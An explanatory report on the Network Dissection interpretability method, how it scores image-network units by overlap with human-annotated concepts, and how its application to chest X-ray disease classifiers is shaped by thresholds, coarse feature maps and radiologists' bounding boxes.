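# Network Dissection as a measure of interpretability, and its use on chest X-ray classifiers

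## Chest X-ray classifiers and what their units are

Network Dissection is a method for naming the units, or internal parts, of an image-recognition network. It records where each unit responds across a large set of pictures and compares those places with regions that people have outlined and named, such as "lamp". If the two overlap enough, the unit gets that name. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed the method at MIT for everyday photographs and rated each layer of a network by how many different names its units received. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied it to networks that read chest X-rays, where the names are signs of disease, parts of the body and pieces of medical equipment. Their motive was trust, since a doctor has little reason to rely on a diagnosis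 if nobody knows what in the image produced it.

### From an X-ray to feature maps

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values. Air looks dark because it lets the beam through, while bone, heart and fluid absorb more of it and look pale. A convolutional network passes this grid through many layers. In a convolutional layer, a small filter (a block of learned weights, often 3 × 3 pixels) slides over the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the sum is larger where the local pattern fits the weights better. The sums form a new grid, called the filter's feature map.

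A layer has many such filters, and each filter, or channel, is a unit. For every image, a unit produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, showing how strongly it responds at each position. Filters in later layers take feature maps as input instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Nobody chooses the patterns; training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels, and the network learns whatever patterns help with that.

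Khakzar and colleagues used DenseNet121 throughout, a design from *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016). It has 121 layers with learned weights. In the standard set-up, the input is 224 by 224 pixels, and the first layer turns it into 64 feature maps of 112 by 112. Pooling then shrinks the maps by replacing each small neighbourhood with its largest value or its average. The maps are 56 by 56 in the first of four blocks of layers, 28 by 28 in the second, 14 by 14 in the third and 7 by 7 in the fourth.

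Inside a block, every layer receives the feature maps of all the layers before it, stacked together, and adds 32 of its own. A map from early in the block reaches the block's end unchanged. Between blocks, the network halves the number of maps. The last block ends with 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which is coarse for a chest X-ray. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 input pixels, although the filters behind it draw on a much wider area.

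### Several yes/no answers at once

After the last block, the network averages each feature map over its cells, which leaves 1,024 numbers. In the version for everyday photographs, the probabilities of 1,000 possible answers must add up to one, so a higher probability for "cat" leaves less for "dog". This would be wrong for X-rays, because one patient can have an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs at the same time. Chest models therefore use multi-label classification, with a separate output for each finding.

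For each finding, the network computes a weighted sum, z, of the 1,024 averages and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The sigmoid is applied to each finding separately, so raising one finding's probability does not lower the others. But all the findings draw on the same 1,024 feature maps, so a single unit can raise or lower several predictions together.

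Training penalizes the network for each finding by −log(p) if the finding is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent, where p is the predicted probability. For a finding that is present, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network predicts a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 if it predicts 0.1. Rare findings contribute few of the "present" penalties, so a network can do fairly well by hardly ever predicting them. In some of their models, Khakzar and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the penalty for present findings by the ratio of negative to positive labels in each batch of training images.

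The approach became prominent with *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), a 121-layer network trained on more than 100,000 X-rays. In detecting pneumonia, it scored higher than the average of four radiologists on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then extended it to 14 diseases. This kind of training doesn't assign meanings to individual units, because the labels apply to whole images and the penalty depends only on the final probabilities.

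### The findings

Most of the radiology terms needed here come from Bankier and colleagues (2024), *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*. Consolidation means that fluid or other material has replaced the air in part of the lung, which makes an evenly pale area on an X-ray. Atelectasis is the partial or complete collapse of a lung, which also looks pale and shows a loss of volume. A pleural effusion is excess fluid between the two membranes around the lung. A small one blunts the sharp angle at the lung's lower outer corner, and a larger one whitens the lower part of the chest. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

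Pneumonia, usually an infection of the lung, is a diagnosis that an X-ray can only suggest, whereas consolidation describes a finding without specifying its cause. Both labels can easily apply to the same pale patch.

The remaining two terms are less settled. "Infiltration" refers loosely to a pale area in the lung. Bankier and colleagues call "infiltrate" obsolete and advise against it, but the World Health Organization's definitions, as restated in *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, include "other infiltrate" for linear or patchy densities that fall short of consolidation. Ground-glass opacity is a haze through which the vessels and airways remain at least partly visible. The 2024 glossary reserves that term for CT scans, but *Bedside Lung Ultrasound During Acute Chest Syndrome in Sickle Cell Disease*, following an earlier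 Fleischner glossary, defined it for plain X-rays as a hazy area in which vessel margins may be indistinct. So "infiltration detector" is a vaguer name for a unit than "lamp detector", even if the label is justified.

### Four datasets

The 2021 work combined four collections of images. Some supply labels for training, and others supply the probe dataset that Network Dissection needs, a set of images marked to show where each concept appears.

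*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these datasets, with 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital, taken between 2002 and 2017. Its training labels come from the written reports that accompany the images. A program with hand-written rules searches each report for 14 observations (twelve kinds of abnormality, support devices such as tubes, and "no finding") and records each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Uncertain labels are common. For consolidation, 12.78% of the training studies are labelled uncertain and only 6.78% positive. Pneumonia is positive in 2.44%, or one study for about every 37 negative ones, an imbalance of the kind that the weighted penalty addresses. Of the network designs that Irvin and colleagues tried, DenseNet121 gave the best results. They fed it images of 320 by 320 pixels, which makes the final feature maps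 10 by 10. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still used the dataset for training.

NIH ChestX-ray8 has both kinds of label. For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) gathered 108,948 frontal X-rays of 32,717 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. They too extracted the labels from reports by computer, for eight findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, effusion, infiltration, mass, nodule, pneumonia and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Infiltration, a term the glossary advises against, is the most frequent label. A radiologist also drew 1,600 boxes on 983 images, marking 200 examples of each finding. Network Dissection can use only these images, which are less than 1% of the collection.

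BrixIA labels X-rays with severity scores instead of disease names. It holds about 4,700 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from the main public hospital in Brescia, Italy, taken during one month at the peak of the first wave, in March and April 2020. Radiologists there divide each lung into an upper, a middle and a lower zone and score each zone from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means no abnormality, 1 means infiltrates in the tissue between the air sacs, 2 means the air sacs are affected as well, and 3 means the air sacs are the dominant site. The six scores add up to a total between 0 and 18. Khakzar and colleagues trained some models to predict the total and others to predict the six zone scores. Neither target includes a label for consolidation, but paler lungs tend to go with worse disease, as *Diagnosing COVID-19 Severity from Chest X-Ray Images Using ViT and CNN Architectures* (2025) notes, so training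 on severity could lead a network to form units that respond to pale patches.

The smallest collection, Covid-CXR, is General Blockchain's *COVID-19 Chest X-ray Segmentations Dataset*. It has 100 images from a public repository, which radiologists annotated with hand-drawn outlines. Its 14 categories cover anatomy (such as the left lung), disease and equipment. Ground-glass opacity has masks on 93 images, consolidation on 32, pleural effusion on two and pneumothorax on one, while the category for chest tubes is empty. ChestX-ray8 has no class for consolidation or ground-glass opacity, so when Khakzar and colleagues report a consolidation detector, their evidence for that name comes from the 32 images with consolidation masks.

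### From heat maps to named units

Most attempts to explain an X-ray model's prediction use a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction. The basic version, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), colours each pixel by how much the score for a finding would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. It weights each unit's map by the score's average sensitivity to the values in that map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part.

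Suppose a Grad-CAM heat map highlights the lower left lung in an X-ray that a model rates as probable pneumonia. The model may be responding to consolidation, to fluid, or to a tube that crosses the same spot. Tubes are common in these images, since 56% of CheXpert's training studies have a positive label for support devices. The heat map could look the same in each case. Grad-CAM starts with a separate map for each unit, which might have helped to tell these possibilities apart, but then adds the maps together.

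Khakzar and colleagues' main complaint about saliency methods is that they identify which regions matter but give no semantic account of what the model found there. Saliency maps can also influence viewers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a user study with ordinary images, in which participants who saw the maps talked more about highlighted details such as legs and tails, while those without maps talked more about general properties such as background and colour. The paper recommends pairing saliency maps with a more global description of the features a network uses.

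Units were a natural place to look for that description because of an earlier finding. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained networks to recognise kinds of places and found units that responded to particular objects, such as table lamps. The training labels named only scenes, but detecting the objects in them evidently helped the networks recognise the scenes. Similarly, a chest X-ray network trained only on severity scores might still form a unit that detects consolidation.

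In the 2014 work, people had to judge what each unit responded to. Bau and colleagues wanted to name units automatically, because a person still has to interpret a visualisation of a unit. They treated each unit as if it were outlining a concept, and scored how well its active region overlapped with the human outline of that concept. They define interpretability as alignment with human concepts, so the overlap score measures it almost by definition.

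Network Dissection defines a unit's interpretability by its overlap with concepts that people have marked in images, and this definition needs testing. A unit can overlap with the outlines of lamps without giving anyone a correct understanding of what it does in the network. A unit with a clear meaning can also score badly because nobody has outlined the right concept. Even if the measure works for photographs, with 1,197 marked concepts, it may not work for chest X-rays, where there are about twenty and the rarest are marked on only ten or so images.

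## How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues compare Network Dissection to the way neuroscientists study single brain cells. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) points out that artificial networks are easier to study than brains, because a researcher can test every unit on a broad range of images.

Scoring leaves the network's weights fixed, needs no further training and ignores the network's predictions. The method therefore works the same way for a network that names scenes, one that rates the severity of COVID-19, or one with random weights, which the authors included in their comparisons.

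### Broden

The original probe dataset, Broden, merges five older collections of annotated images, and its labels fall into six categories. According to Bau, the tests used more than 60,000 images.

| Category | Where the labels come from | Average number of images per concept | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
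| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Colour | A computer program | 59,250 | 11 |

Masks for objects, parts and materials follow their outlines. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so their masks cover every pixel. For colours, a program gives each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

To merge the collections, the researchers combined synonyms and dropped position words such as "left" and "top", so that every label became an ordinary English word. They excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. If a collection marks a black pixel as part of a cat's left front leg, the pixel counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

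The table's rows add up to 1,376 concepts, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives the total as 1,197. The difference is probably due to words that belong to more than one category, such as "skyscraper", which is both an object and a scene.

### From a feature map to a mask

A feature map contains numbers, while a concept mask only records whether each pixel shows the concept. To compare them, the method first needs a level above which a unit counts as active. For each unit, it pools the values from every position of every feature map in the probe dataset and picks the threshold T so that

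P(a > T) = 0.005,

where a is the unit's value at a randomly chosen position. With 60,000 images and feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, for example, a unit produces 2.94 million values, and about 14,700 of them exceed T.

Each unit has its own threshold because units differ in scale. A value of 3 may be routine for one unit and exceptional for another. The rule also gives every unit the same share of active positions. If a unit responds strongly only to something rare, part of its active area therefore falls on whatever produces its next strongest response.

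The feature map is also much coarser than the mask, so the method enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. It places each cell's value at the centre of the cell's receptive field, which is the patch of the image that can affect that cell. It then fills in the pixels between these centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells' values. For instance, a pixel midway between a cell with the value 8 and a neighbour with the value 4 gets the value 6.

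The method applies the threshold only after enlarging the map. Pixels at or above T become active and the rest inactive. If T is 5 in the example just given, the active region extends three quarters of the way from the first cell to the second. The smooth outlines in published pictures of units come from this interpolation, since the network computes no values between the cells. The choice of interpolation also affects the scores slightly. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code from the same laboratory, comes with a warning that its results differ slightly from the original because it enlarges the maps with a different function.

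### The overlap score

The score for unit k and concept c is their intersection over union (IoU) across the dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

For an image x, M(x) is the set of pixels where unit k is active, and L(x) is the set of pixels marked as concept c. The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in". The intersection contains the pixels that are both active and marked, and the union contains the pixels that are active, marked, or both. A perfect match scores 1, and a unit whose active pixels never overlap the concept scores 0.

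The sums run over all images that have at least one label in the same category as the concept. Without this restriction, many units would get unfairly low scores. The texture images, for example, may well show lamps that nobody outlined, and responding to them would lower a lamp unit's score. The sums still include many images that have other labelled objects but no lamps, so responding to the wrong things does lower a unit's score.

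The method adds up the pixels across all images before it divides, so images with large active or marked regions affect the score more than they would if it scored each image separately and averaged the results.

For scenes and textures, the mask covers the whole image, so every active pixel in a "striped" image counts as a hit wherever it lies. The score then depends on which images activate the unit and how much of each image the active pixels cover. A match of this kind is weaker evidence than a match with the outline of a lamp, although both give the same kind of score.

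### A worked example

Suppose the probe dataset has only five images, and the masks and feature maps are both 4-by-4 grids, so the maps don't need to be enlarged. The cells are numbered from 1 to 16, row by row from the top left. The concepts are "lamp" and "curtain", both objects.

There are 80 cells in all. Because 0.5% of 80 is less than one cell, this example sets the threshold T so that the unit is active in one eighth of the cells, which is ten. Suppose T is then 5. In image A, a bedroom, the second row of the feature map is 1, 9, 7, 6, and no other cell has a value above 3. The active cells are therefore 6, 7 and 8. The lamp occupies cells 6 and 7, and a curtain on the right-hand side occupies cells 4, 8, 12 and 16.

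Image B shows a desk with a large lamp, image C shows a curtained window, and image D shows a street at night, where the unit responds to a car's two headlights. Image E is a close-up of a fabric, and its only label is the texture "striped". The unit is active in two of E's cells, which count towards the ten, but E has no object label, so the sums for "lamp" and "curtain" exclude it.

| Image | Active cells | Lamp cells | Intersection | Union | Curtain cells | Intersection | Union |
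|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7 | 2 | 3 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 10, 11 | 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 | 2 | 5 | none | 0 | 2 |
| C | 5 | none | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 13 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 9, 12 | none | 0 | 2 | none | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | | | 4 | 11 | | 2 | 16 |

The unit scores 4/11, or 0.36, for "lamp" and 2/16, or 0.13, for "curtain". Its best match is "lamp", so Network Dissection labels it a lamp detector.

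The street scene adds 2 to the union for "lamp" and nothing to the intersection. If the dataset had a hundred more such images and the threshold stayed the same, the score would fall to 4/211, or 0.02. The unit would respond to lamps exactly as before, but "lamp" would no longer be an accurate label because the unit would mostly be responding to headlights.

### From scores to a count of concepts

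Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes this cut-off for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. It is low partly because a unit is counted as active at a fixed 0.5% of positions, so it cannot cover much of a concept that fills a large part of many images. Even the examples that Bau and colleagues feature on the method's website are far from a perfect match. A train detector scores 0.293, and a house detector from a different network scores 0.070.

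MIT CSAIL's results page *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows how scores vary across a whole layer. It lists the best label and score for each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image network, here trained to recognise places. The highest score is 0.19, for a car detector, and only 16 units reach about 0.10 or more. The 102 detectors cover only 64 concepts because many share a label; for example, six detect grass and five detect trees.

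A layer can be rated by its total number of detectors, here 102, or by its number of unique detectors, here 64, which counts each concept once however many units match it. Bau and colleagues use the unique count. It treats a word in two categories as two concepts, so "skyscraper" appears among the 64 both as an object and as a scene. Of the 64 concepts, 20 are textures and 7 are scenes, including "skyscraper", so more than two fifths come from labels that cover whole images.

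The longer account by Zhou and colleagues also considers a third measure, the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units. Among the designs they tested, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, but VGG had the highest ratio. They preferred the plain count because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts, which is true, but it also favours wide layers, which have more units that might match a concept.

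The cut-off also affects the counts. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that different cut-offs leave the order of the networks unchanged. In the list for one AlexNet layer, which gives scores to two decimals, 28 units have a score of 0.04, but only 12 of them are above the cut-off and count as detectors. Raising the cut-off to 0.045 would leave 90 detectors for 57 concepts, and lowering it to 0.035 would give 118 detectors for 70 concepts. A change in the cut-off moves every network's count in the same direction, so the ranking of very different networks could well stay the same, but a gap of five or six concepts between two similar networks is less reliable.

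### What counts as interpretable

Alignment with human concepts is a narrower standard than the everyday sense of "interpretable", because each unit must match one named concept by itself. Bau and colleagues expected networks to often represent a concept with a combination of units, as earlier work had found. They measured single units anyway because they wanted to find out how far a network separates concepts from one another. In his thesis, Bau calls the idea of one neuron per concept simplistic and says that most neuroscientists now favour a distributed code. He treats the one-neuron idea as a starting point that makes the question measurable. Later methods, such as Net2Vec, look for concepts in combinations of units.

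A layer's score therefore doesn't measure how much information the layer holds. Rotating a layer mixed its units without losing any information, but the number of unique detectors dropped sharply.

A unit with a broad but sensible meaning can also score badly. Bau and colleagues mention a unit in GoogLeNet, another image network, that responds to both horses and dogs. When the method tests this unit for "dog", it counts all the active pixels on horses as errors, and when it tests for "horse", it counts those on dogs. A person would probably call the unit an animal detector. The method can find that description only if the vocabulary has a label that covers both animals, and even then the unit's score would be lower for every other animal it ignored.

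The authors acknowledge that a unit scores badly if Broden lacks its concept, and they planned to add more concepts in later versions. A unit with a low score may therefore respond either to a jumble of unrelated things or to one thing that nobody has labelled. A high score is more informative, but it shows only that the unit matches the concept better than it matches the others on the list. In the worked example, "lamp" scored higher than "curtain", but "bright spot" might have scored higher still if it had been on the list.

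Bau and colleagues also call the IoU an objective confidence score that is comparable across networks. This claim is fair if the networks are scored with the same images, concepts and settings, but it does not extend to scores from different versions of the method.

### How later versions differ

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the human masks with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel of an image. This model can mark as many new images as needed, including images that another network has generated, which have no human masks. For a place classifier trained on Places365, the researchers used photographs from that dataset that had been held out of training.

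The vocabulary grew to 1,825 concepts, but most of the new ones are artificial parts. The researchers added four for each of the 335 object classes (the top, bottom, left and right half of the box around the object), which makes 1,340 concepts. The segmentation model's own mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, so a unit's score in this version measures its agreement with outlines that are often wrong.

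The activation threshold changed too, and each unit is now active at 1% of positions, twice the earlier share. The detector cut-off stayed at 0.04. Both values are set in *dissect_all.sh*, a script in the published code. The 2020 paper writes the IoU as the probability that a random position is both active and marked, divided by the probability that it is at least one of the two. This is equivalent to dividing pixel counts, but the counts now come from all the held-out images, since the segmentation model labels every one. In the worked example, including image E would lower the score for "lamp" from 4/11 to 4/13, or 0.31.

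The same paper has an example of how a low score can understate what a unit does. One unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 9.0%. The researchers used the unit's highest value in each image to decide whether the image showed an aeroplane. On ImageNet, a different collection of photographs, this achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for images with and without aeroplanes) of 85.6%. The unit was much better at detecting whether an image contained an aeroplane than at tracing the aeroplane's outline, which is what IoU measures.

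For chest X-rays, Khakzar and colleagues returned to human annotations and the 0.5% threshold, and kept the cut-off of 0.04. They describe thresholding the feature map both before and after enlarging it, but their formula for the final mask matches the original method, which enlarges the map first and then compares it with T.

| | Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Bau and colleagues, 2020 | Khakzar and colleagues, 2021 |
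|---|---|---|---|
| Probe images | Broden | Held-out photographs from Places365 | Annotated chest X-rays from ChestX-ray8 and Covid-CXR |
| Source of masks | Mostly human annotation | Segmentation model | Radiologists' boxes and outlines |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 | About 20 |
| Share of positions above T | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Images in the sums | Those with a label in the concept's category | All | Only those that contain the concept |
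| Cut-off for a detector | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Main result for a layer or model | Unique detectors | Concepts matched, by type, and units per concept | Total detectors, by type |

The most important change in the X-ray version is that the sums for a concept run only over images that contain it. In the worked example, this leaves images A and B for "lamp", and the score rises from 0.36 to 4/8, or 0.50. For "curtain", it leaves A and C, and the score rises from 0.13 to 2/12, or 0.17. The unit's responses have not changed, but its response to the headlights in image D no longer affects either score, and its responses to additional street scenes would not either.

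This rule makes some sense for medical images. In ChestX-ray8, the radiologist marked examples of eight findings but did not outline everything visible in each image, so an X-ray with a box for a nodule might also show an effusion that has no box. Leaving such images out of the effusion score avoids penalising an effusion unit for a correct response, but it also removes the main check on false alarms. A unit that responds to pale patches of every kind can score well on "consolidation", because the sums include only images with marked consolidation and omit its responses to pale patches in other patients. Within the included images, active areas outside the mask still lower the score.

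Khakzar and colleagues describe the result as an average IoU, but their formula, like the original, divides one sum by another, which can give a different number. For "lamp" in images A and B, the separate scores are 2/3 and 2/5, which average 0.53, while the pooled score is 0.50. Some chest findings have few images, so a single X-ray with a very large outline can dominate the pooled score.

The 2017 work rated a layer mainly by its number of unique detectors, whereas the main chart in the X-ray paper shows each model's total number of detectors, broken down by concept. When the vocabulary has only about twenty concepts, the total has more room to vary, since the unique count can't exceed about twenty. But the total can rise without any gain in variety. A model with 40 units that all match "cardiomegaly" has 40 detectors but only one unique detector, so a higher total means a broader set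 of concepts only if the breakdown supports it.

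## What the formula implies for chest X-ray annotations

A unit's overlap score depends on how much of the image the unit marks and how much the concept covers, as well as on what the unit responds to, so some correct detectors can't reach the cut-off of 0.04, while some units can pass it without locating anything. These claims rest on this report's own arithmetic, not on results from the papers. The arithmetic gives limits on the possible scores, not measurements of an actual network.

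### Best possible scores and chance scores

Let m be the share of the image area that a unit marks as active, and let a be the share that the concept mask covers, both taken over all the images in the sums. The shared area can't be larger than the smaller region, and the combined area can't be smaller than the larger one. The best possible IoU is therefore

min(m, a) / max(m, a).

If the unit's active pixels have nothing to do with the concept's position, a share m of the concept's area will be active by coincidence. The expected shared area is then ma, and the chance score is about

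ma / (m + a − ma).

Both formulas assume that enlarging a feature map does not change the fraction of it that is active. The second also assumes that the unit is no more active in images where the concept covers a larger area.

If a lung covers 15% of every image and m is 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.005/0.15, or 0.033. Even a unit that responded only to the lung would fail the 0.04 cut-off, as would a unit for any other structure that covers more than 12.5% of every image.

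Findings can score much higher because most images don't have them. If a finding appears in one image in eight and covers 10% of each of those images, a unit can mark 4% of each and nothing in the others. Its score can then reach 0.04/0.10, or 0.40.

The chance score is always lower than both m and a, so a unit that marks only 0.5% of the area of images with a finding will not pass by chance. But suppose the boxes cover 20% of the area of those images and the unit marks 5%. The expected shared area is 1% and the combined area is 24%, which gives a score of 0.042. The unit would count as a detector even though its active regions are unrelated to the finding's location. It marks ten times as much of the area in those images as it does on average, so something about them must activate it. That could be the finding, but it could also be a tube or the look of an X-ray taken at the bedside.

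Summing only over images with the concept makes such passes easier. If the finding appears in one image in twenty, half of this unit's activity must lie in other images. The original method would add that area to the union if the other images had labels in the same category, lowering the score to 0.034. The X-ray version leaves it out, so the score stays at 0.042.

Chance scores on real X-rays are probably higher than the formula predicts, because the chest is in roughly the same position in every image. If the boxes and the unit's activity always fall in the same half of the image, the expected score in this example doubles to 0.087.

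### The same arithmetic with real boxes

Wang and colleagues described 1,600 marked examples on 983 images, but the released set has only 984 boxes on 880 images, according to *Thoracic Disease Identification and Localization with Limited Supervision* (2017). This is an average of 123 boxes per finding. Adding the 100 images of Covid-CXR would bring the probe dataset to 980 images, so a typical finding would have a box on about one image in eight.

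The box sizes are average areas, calculated from 204 boxes in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023). The mean is the right figure because Network Dissection adds up pixels across images before it divides. The table applies the two formulas to these averages. "Even" means the unit marks 0.5% of the total area of the images with the finding, and "concentrated" means it is active only in those images and marks 4% of the area of each.

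| Finding | Share of image inside the box | Best score, even | Best score, concentrated | Chance score, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.5% | 0.949 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Atelectasis | 3.2% | 0.155 | 0.805 | 0.018 |
| Mass | 4.8% | 0.105 | 0.837 | 0.022 |
| Pneumothorax | 5.3% | 0.095 | 0.760 | 0.023 |
| Effusion | 5.9% | 0.085 | 0.678 | 0.024 |
| Infiltration | 11.4% | 0.044 | 0.351 | 0.031 |
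| Pneumonia | 15.2% | 0.033 | 0.263 | 0.033 |
| Cardiomegaly | 17.6% | 0.028 | 0.228 | 0.034 |

A unit whose activity is spread evenly across images can't qualify as a detector for pneumonia or cardiomegaly, however well it locates them. To qualify for cardiomegaly, a unit must mark at least 0.7% of the area of the images with an enlarged heart. A single cut-off of 0.04 is also much stricter for small findings than for large ones, because a score of 0.05 is ten times the chance score for a nodule but only about one and a half times the chance score for cardiomegaly.

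### Why left-lung detectors are possible

Khakzar and colleagues report left-lung detectors in models trained on the BrixIA severity scores, which seems to contradict the first calculation. The discrepancy probably comes from their choice of images for setting the activation threshold. They set it over "all images in the dataset", but do not specify whether this means one annotated collection or both together.

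Only Covid-CXR has masks for the left lung, on 99 of its 100 images. If those 100 images alone set the activation threshold, and the lung covers 15% of each, the best score is still about 0.03 and no unit can pass. If all 980 annotated images set it, a unit's active area must average 0.5% across the whole pool but can be larger in Covid-CXR. To pass, the unit needs to mark slightly more than 0.6% of the area of the Covid-CXR images, all of it inside the left lung. If half of its active area falls outside the lung, it needs to mark about 1.25%.

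A pooled threshold therefore makes left-lung detectors possible but less convincing. A unit that was active only in Covid-CXR images, at random positions, would mark 4.9% of their area and score 0.038 for the left lung by chance. If it were slightly more active near the middle of the image, it would pass the cut-off. Such a unit might be responding to the contrast or borders of images from a different source. Alternatively, the left lung may cover less than 12.5% of these images, in which case a few units could pass even with a threshold set on Covid-CXR alone.

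### Coarse feature maps

With an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each of DenseNet121's last feature maps has 49 cells. A share of 0.5% is 0.245 cells per image, or about one active cell in every four images. A lung unit in this layer would therefore have no active region in most X-rays, and the lung's whole area in those images would lower the unit's score.

Each cell covers 2% of the image, about four times the area of an average nodule's box. A unit that marks exactly one cell around each nodule can score at most 0.26. Interpolation can shrink or enlarge the active region. For example, a cell at twice the threshold and surrounded by zeros marks about 0.6 of a cell's area. The share of active pixels can therefore also differ somewhat from 0.5%.

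Khakzar and colleagues do not state their input size. At the 320 by 320 pixels that Irvin and colleagues used for CheXpert, the last layer's grid is 10 by 10, with an average of one active cell in every two images. At 1,024 by 1,024, the grid is 32 by 32, with about five active cells per image, and an average nodule's box covers about five cells instead of a quarter of one. Earlier layers have finer grids at any input size.

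Wollek and colleagues tested how resolution affects overlap, using saliency maps instead of single units. They trained DenseNet121 at five input sizes, drew boxes around the bright regions of its Grad-CAM maps and counted how often one of these boxes reached an IoU of 0.1 with the radiologist's box. The count for nodules rose from 0 of 18 at 256 by 256 pixels to 11 of 18 at 1,024 by 1,024. For cardiomegaly, it fell from 27 of 28 images to 15.

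For cardiomegaly, overlap fell by almost half at the higher resolution, but the model did not get worse at recognising the condition. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with cardiomegaly above a random one without it, was 0.906 at the lower resolution and 0.908 at the higher. Wollek and colleagues saw that the high-resolution model still focused on the heart but on only part of the box, which reduced the overlap.

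They interpret the failure on nodules as a sign that low resolution forces a model to use spurious features. That may be true, since a small nodule nearly vanishes when the image shrinks. But they acknowledge that IoU penalises very large boxes. At 256 pixels, a region of four cells around a nodule can't reach an IoU of 0.1 even if the nodule activated it, so the grid alone could explain some of the misses.

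### What the radiologists marked

To make the boxes in ChestX-ray8, Wang and colleagues gave a board-certified radiologist one image and one finding at a time, and the radiologist boxed only that finding. They say that each place where the finding appeared got its own box. But according to *Using Radiomics as Prior Knowledge for Thorax Disease Classification and Localization* (2020), the dataset has only one box per image, even for pneumonia and infiltration, which can appear in several places. If a unit correctly responds to a second, unboxed patch of pneumonia, the score counts that response as an error.

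In *Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis* (2021), an experienced radiologist reviewed the boxes and found that their coverage varied widely for effusion, infiltration and pneumonia. Some boxes included the mediastinum, the part of the chest between the lungs, where infiltration or pneumonia may not occur. The radiologist redrew some of the pneumonia boxes.

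Even a carefully drawn box includes pixels outside the finding. An oval fills 79% of the smallest box around it, so a unit that traced an oval mass perfectly would score 0.79. A triangular effusion fills half of its box, and a thin diagonal line fills almost none. Since the cut-off is 0.04, these losses rarely change whether a unit passes, but a loose box also raises the score expected by chance. The hand-drawn outlines in Covid-CXR avoid the problem for consolidation and ground-glass opacity, so scores for these concepts are not directly comparable with scores for the boxed findings.

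Some findings have hardly any specific location to mark. The NIH collection's image-level labels later grew to 14 diseases with the addition of consolidation, oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), emphysema, fibrosis, hernia and pleural thickening. *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022) calls all six of these diffuse and says that locating them is not clinically meaningful. That claim is plausible for emphysema, which can affect the whole of both lungs, but too broad for consolidation, which the Covid-CXR radiologists outlined.

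CheXlocalize, a collection of expert outlines for ten findings on Stanford X-rays, can be used to measure how closely radiologists agree on such outlines. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same test images. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) treats the match between the two groups as an upper limit on performance, set by differences between readers. The highest mean IoU was 0.72, for cardiomegaly, even though the three radiologists knew which findings were present. For consolidation, Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the reference outlines more than twice as well as the three radiologists' outlines did. A coarse heat map is unlikely to locate consolidation better than a radiologist, so the readers probably disagreed about where its edges lie.

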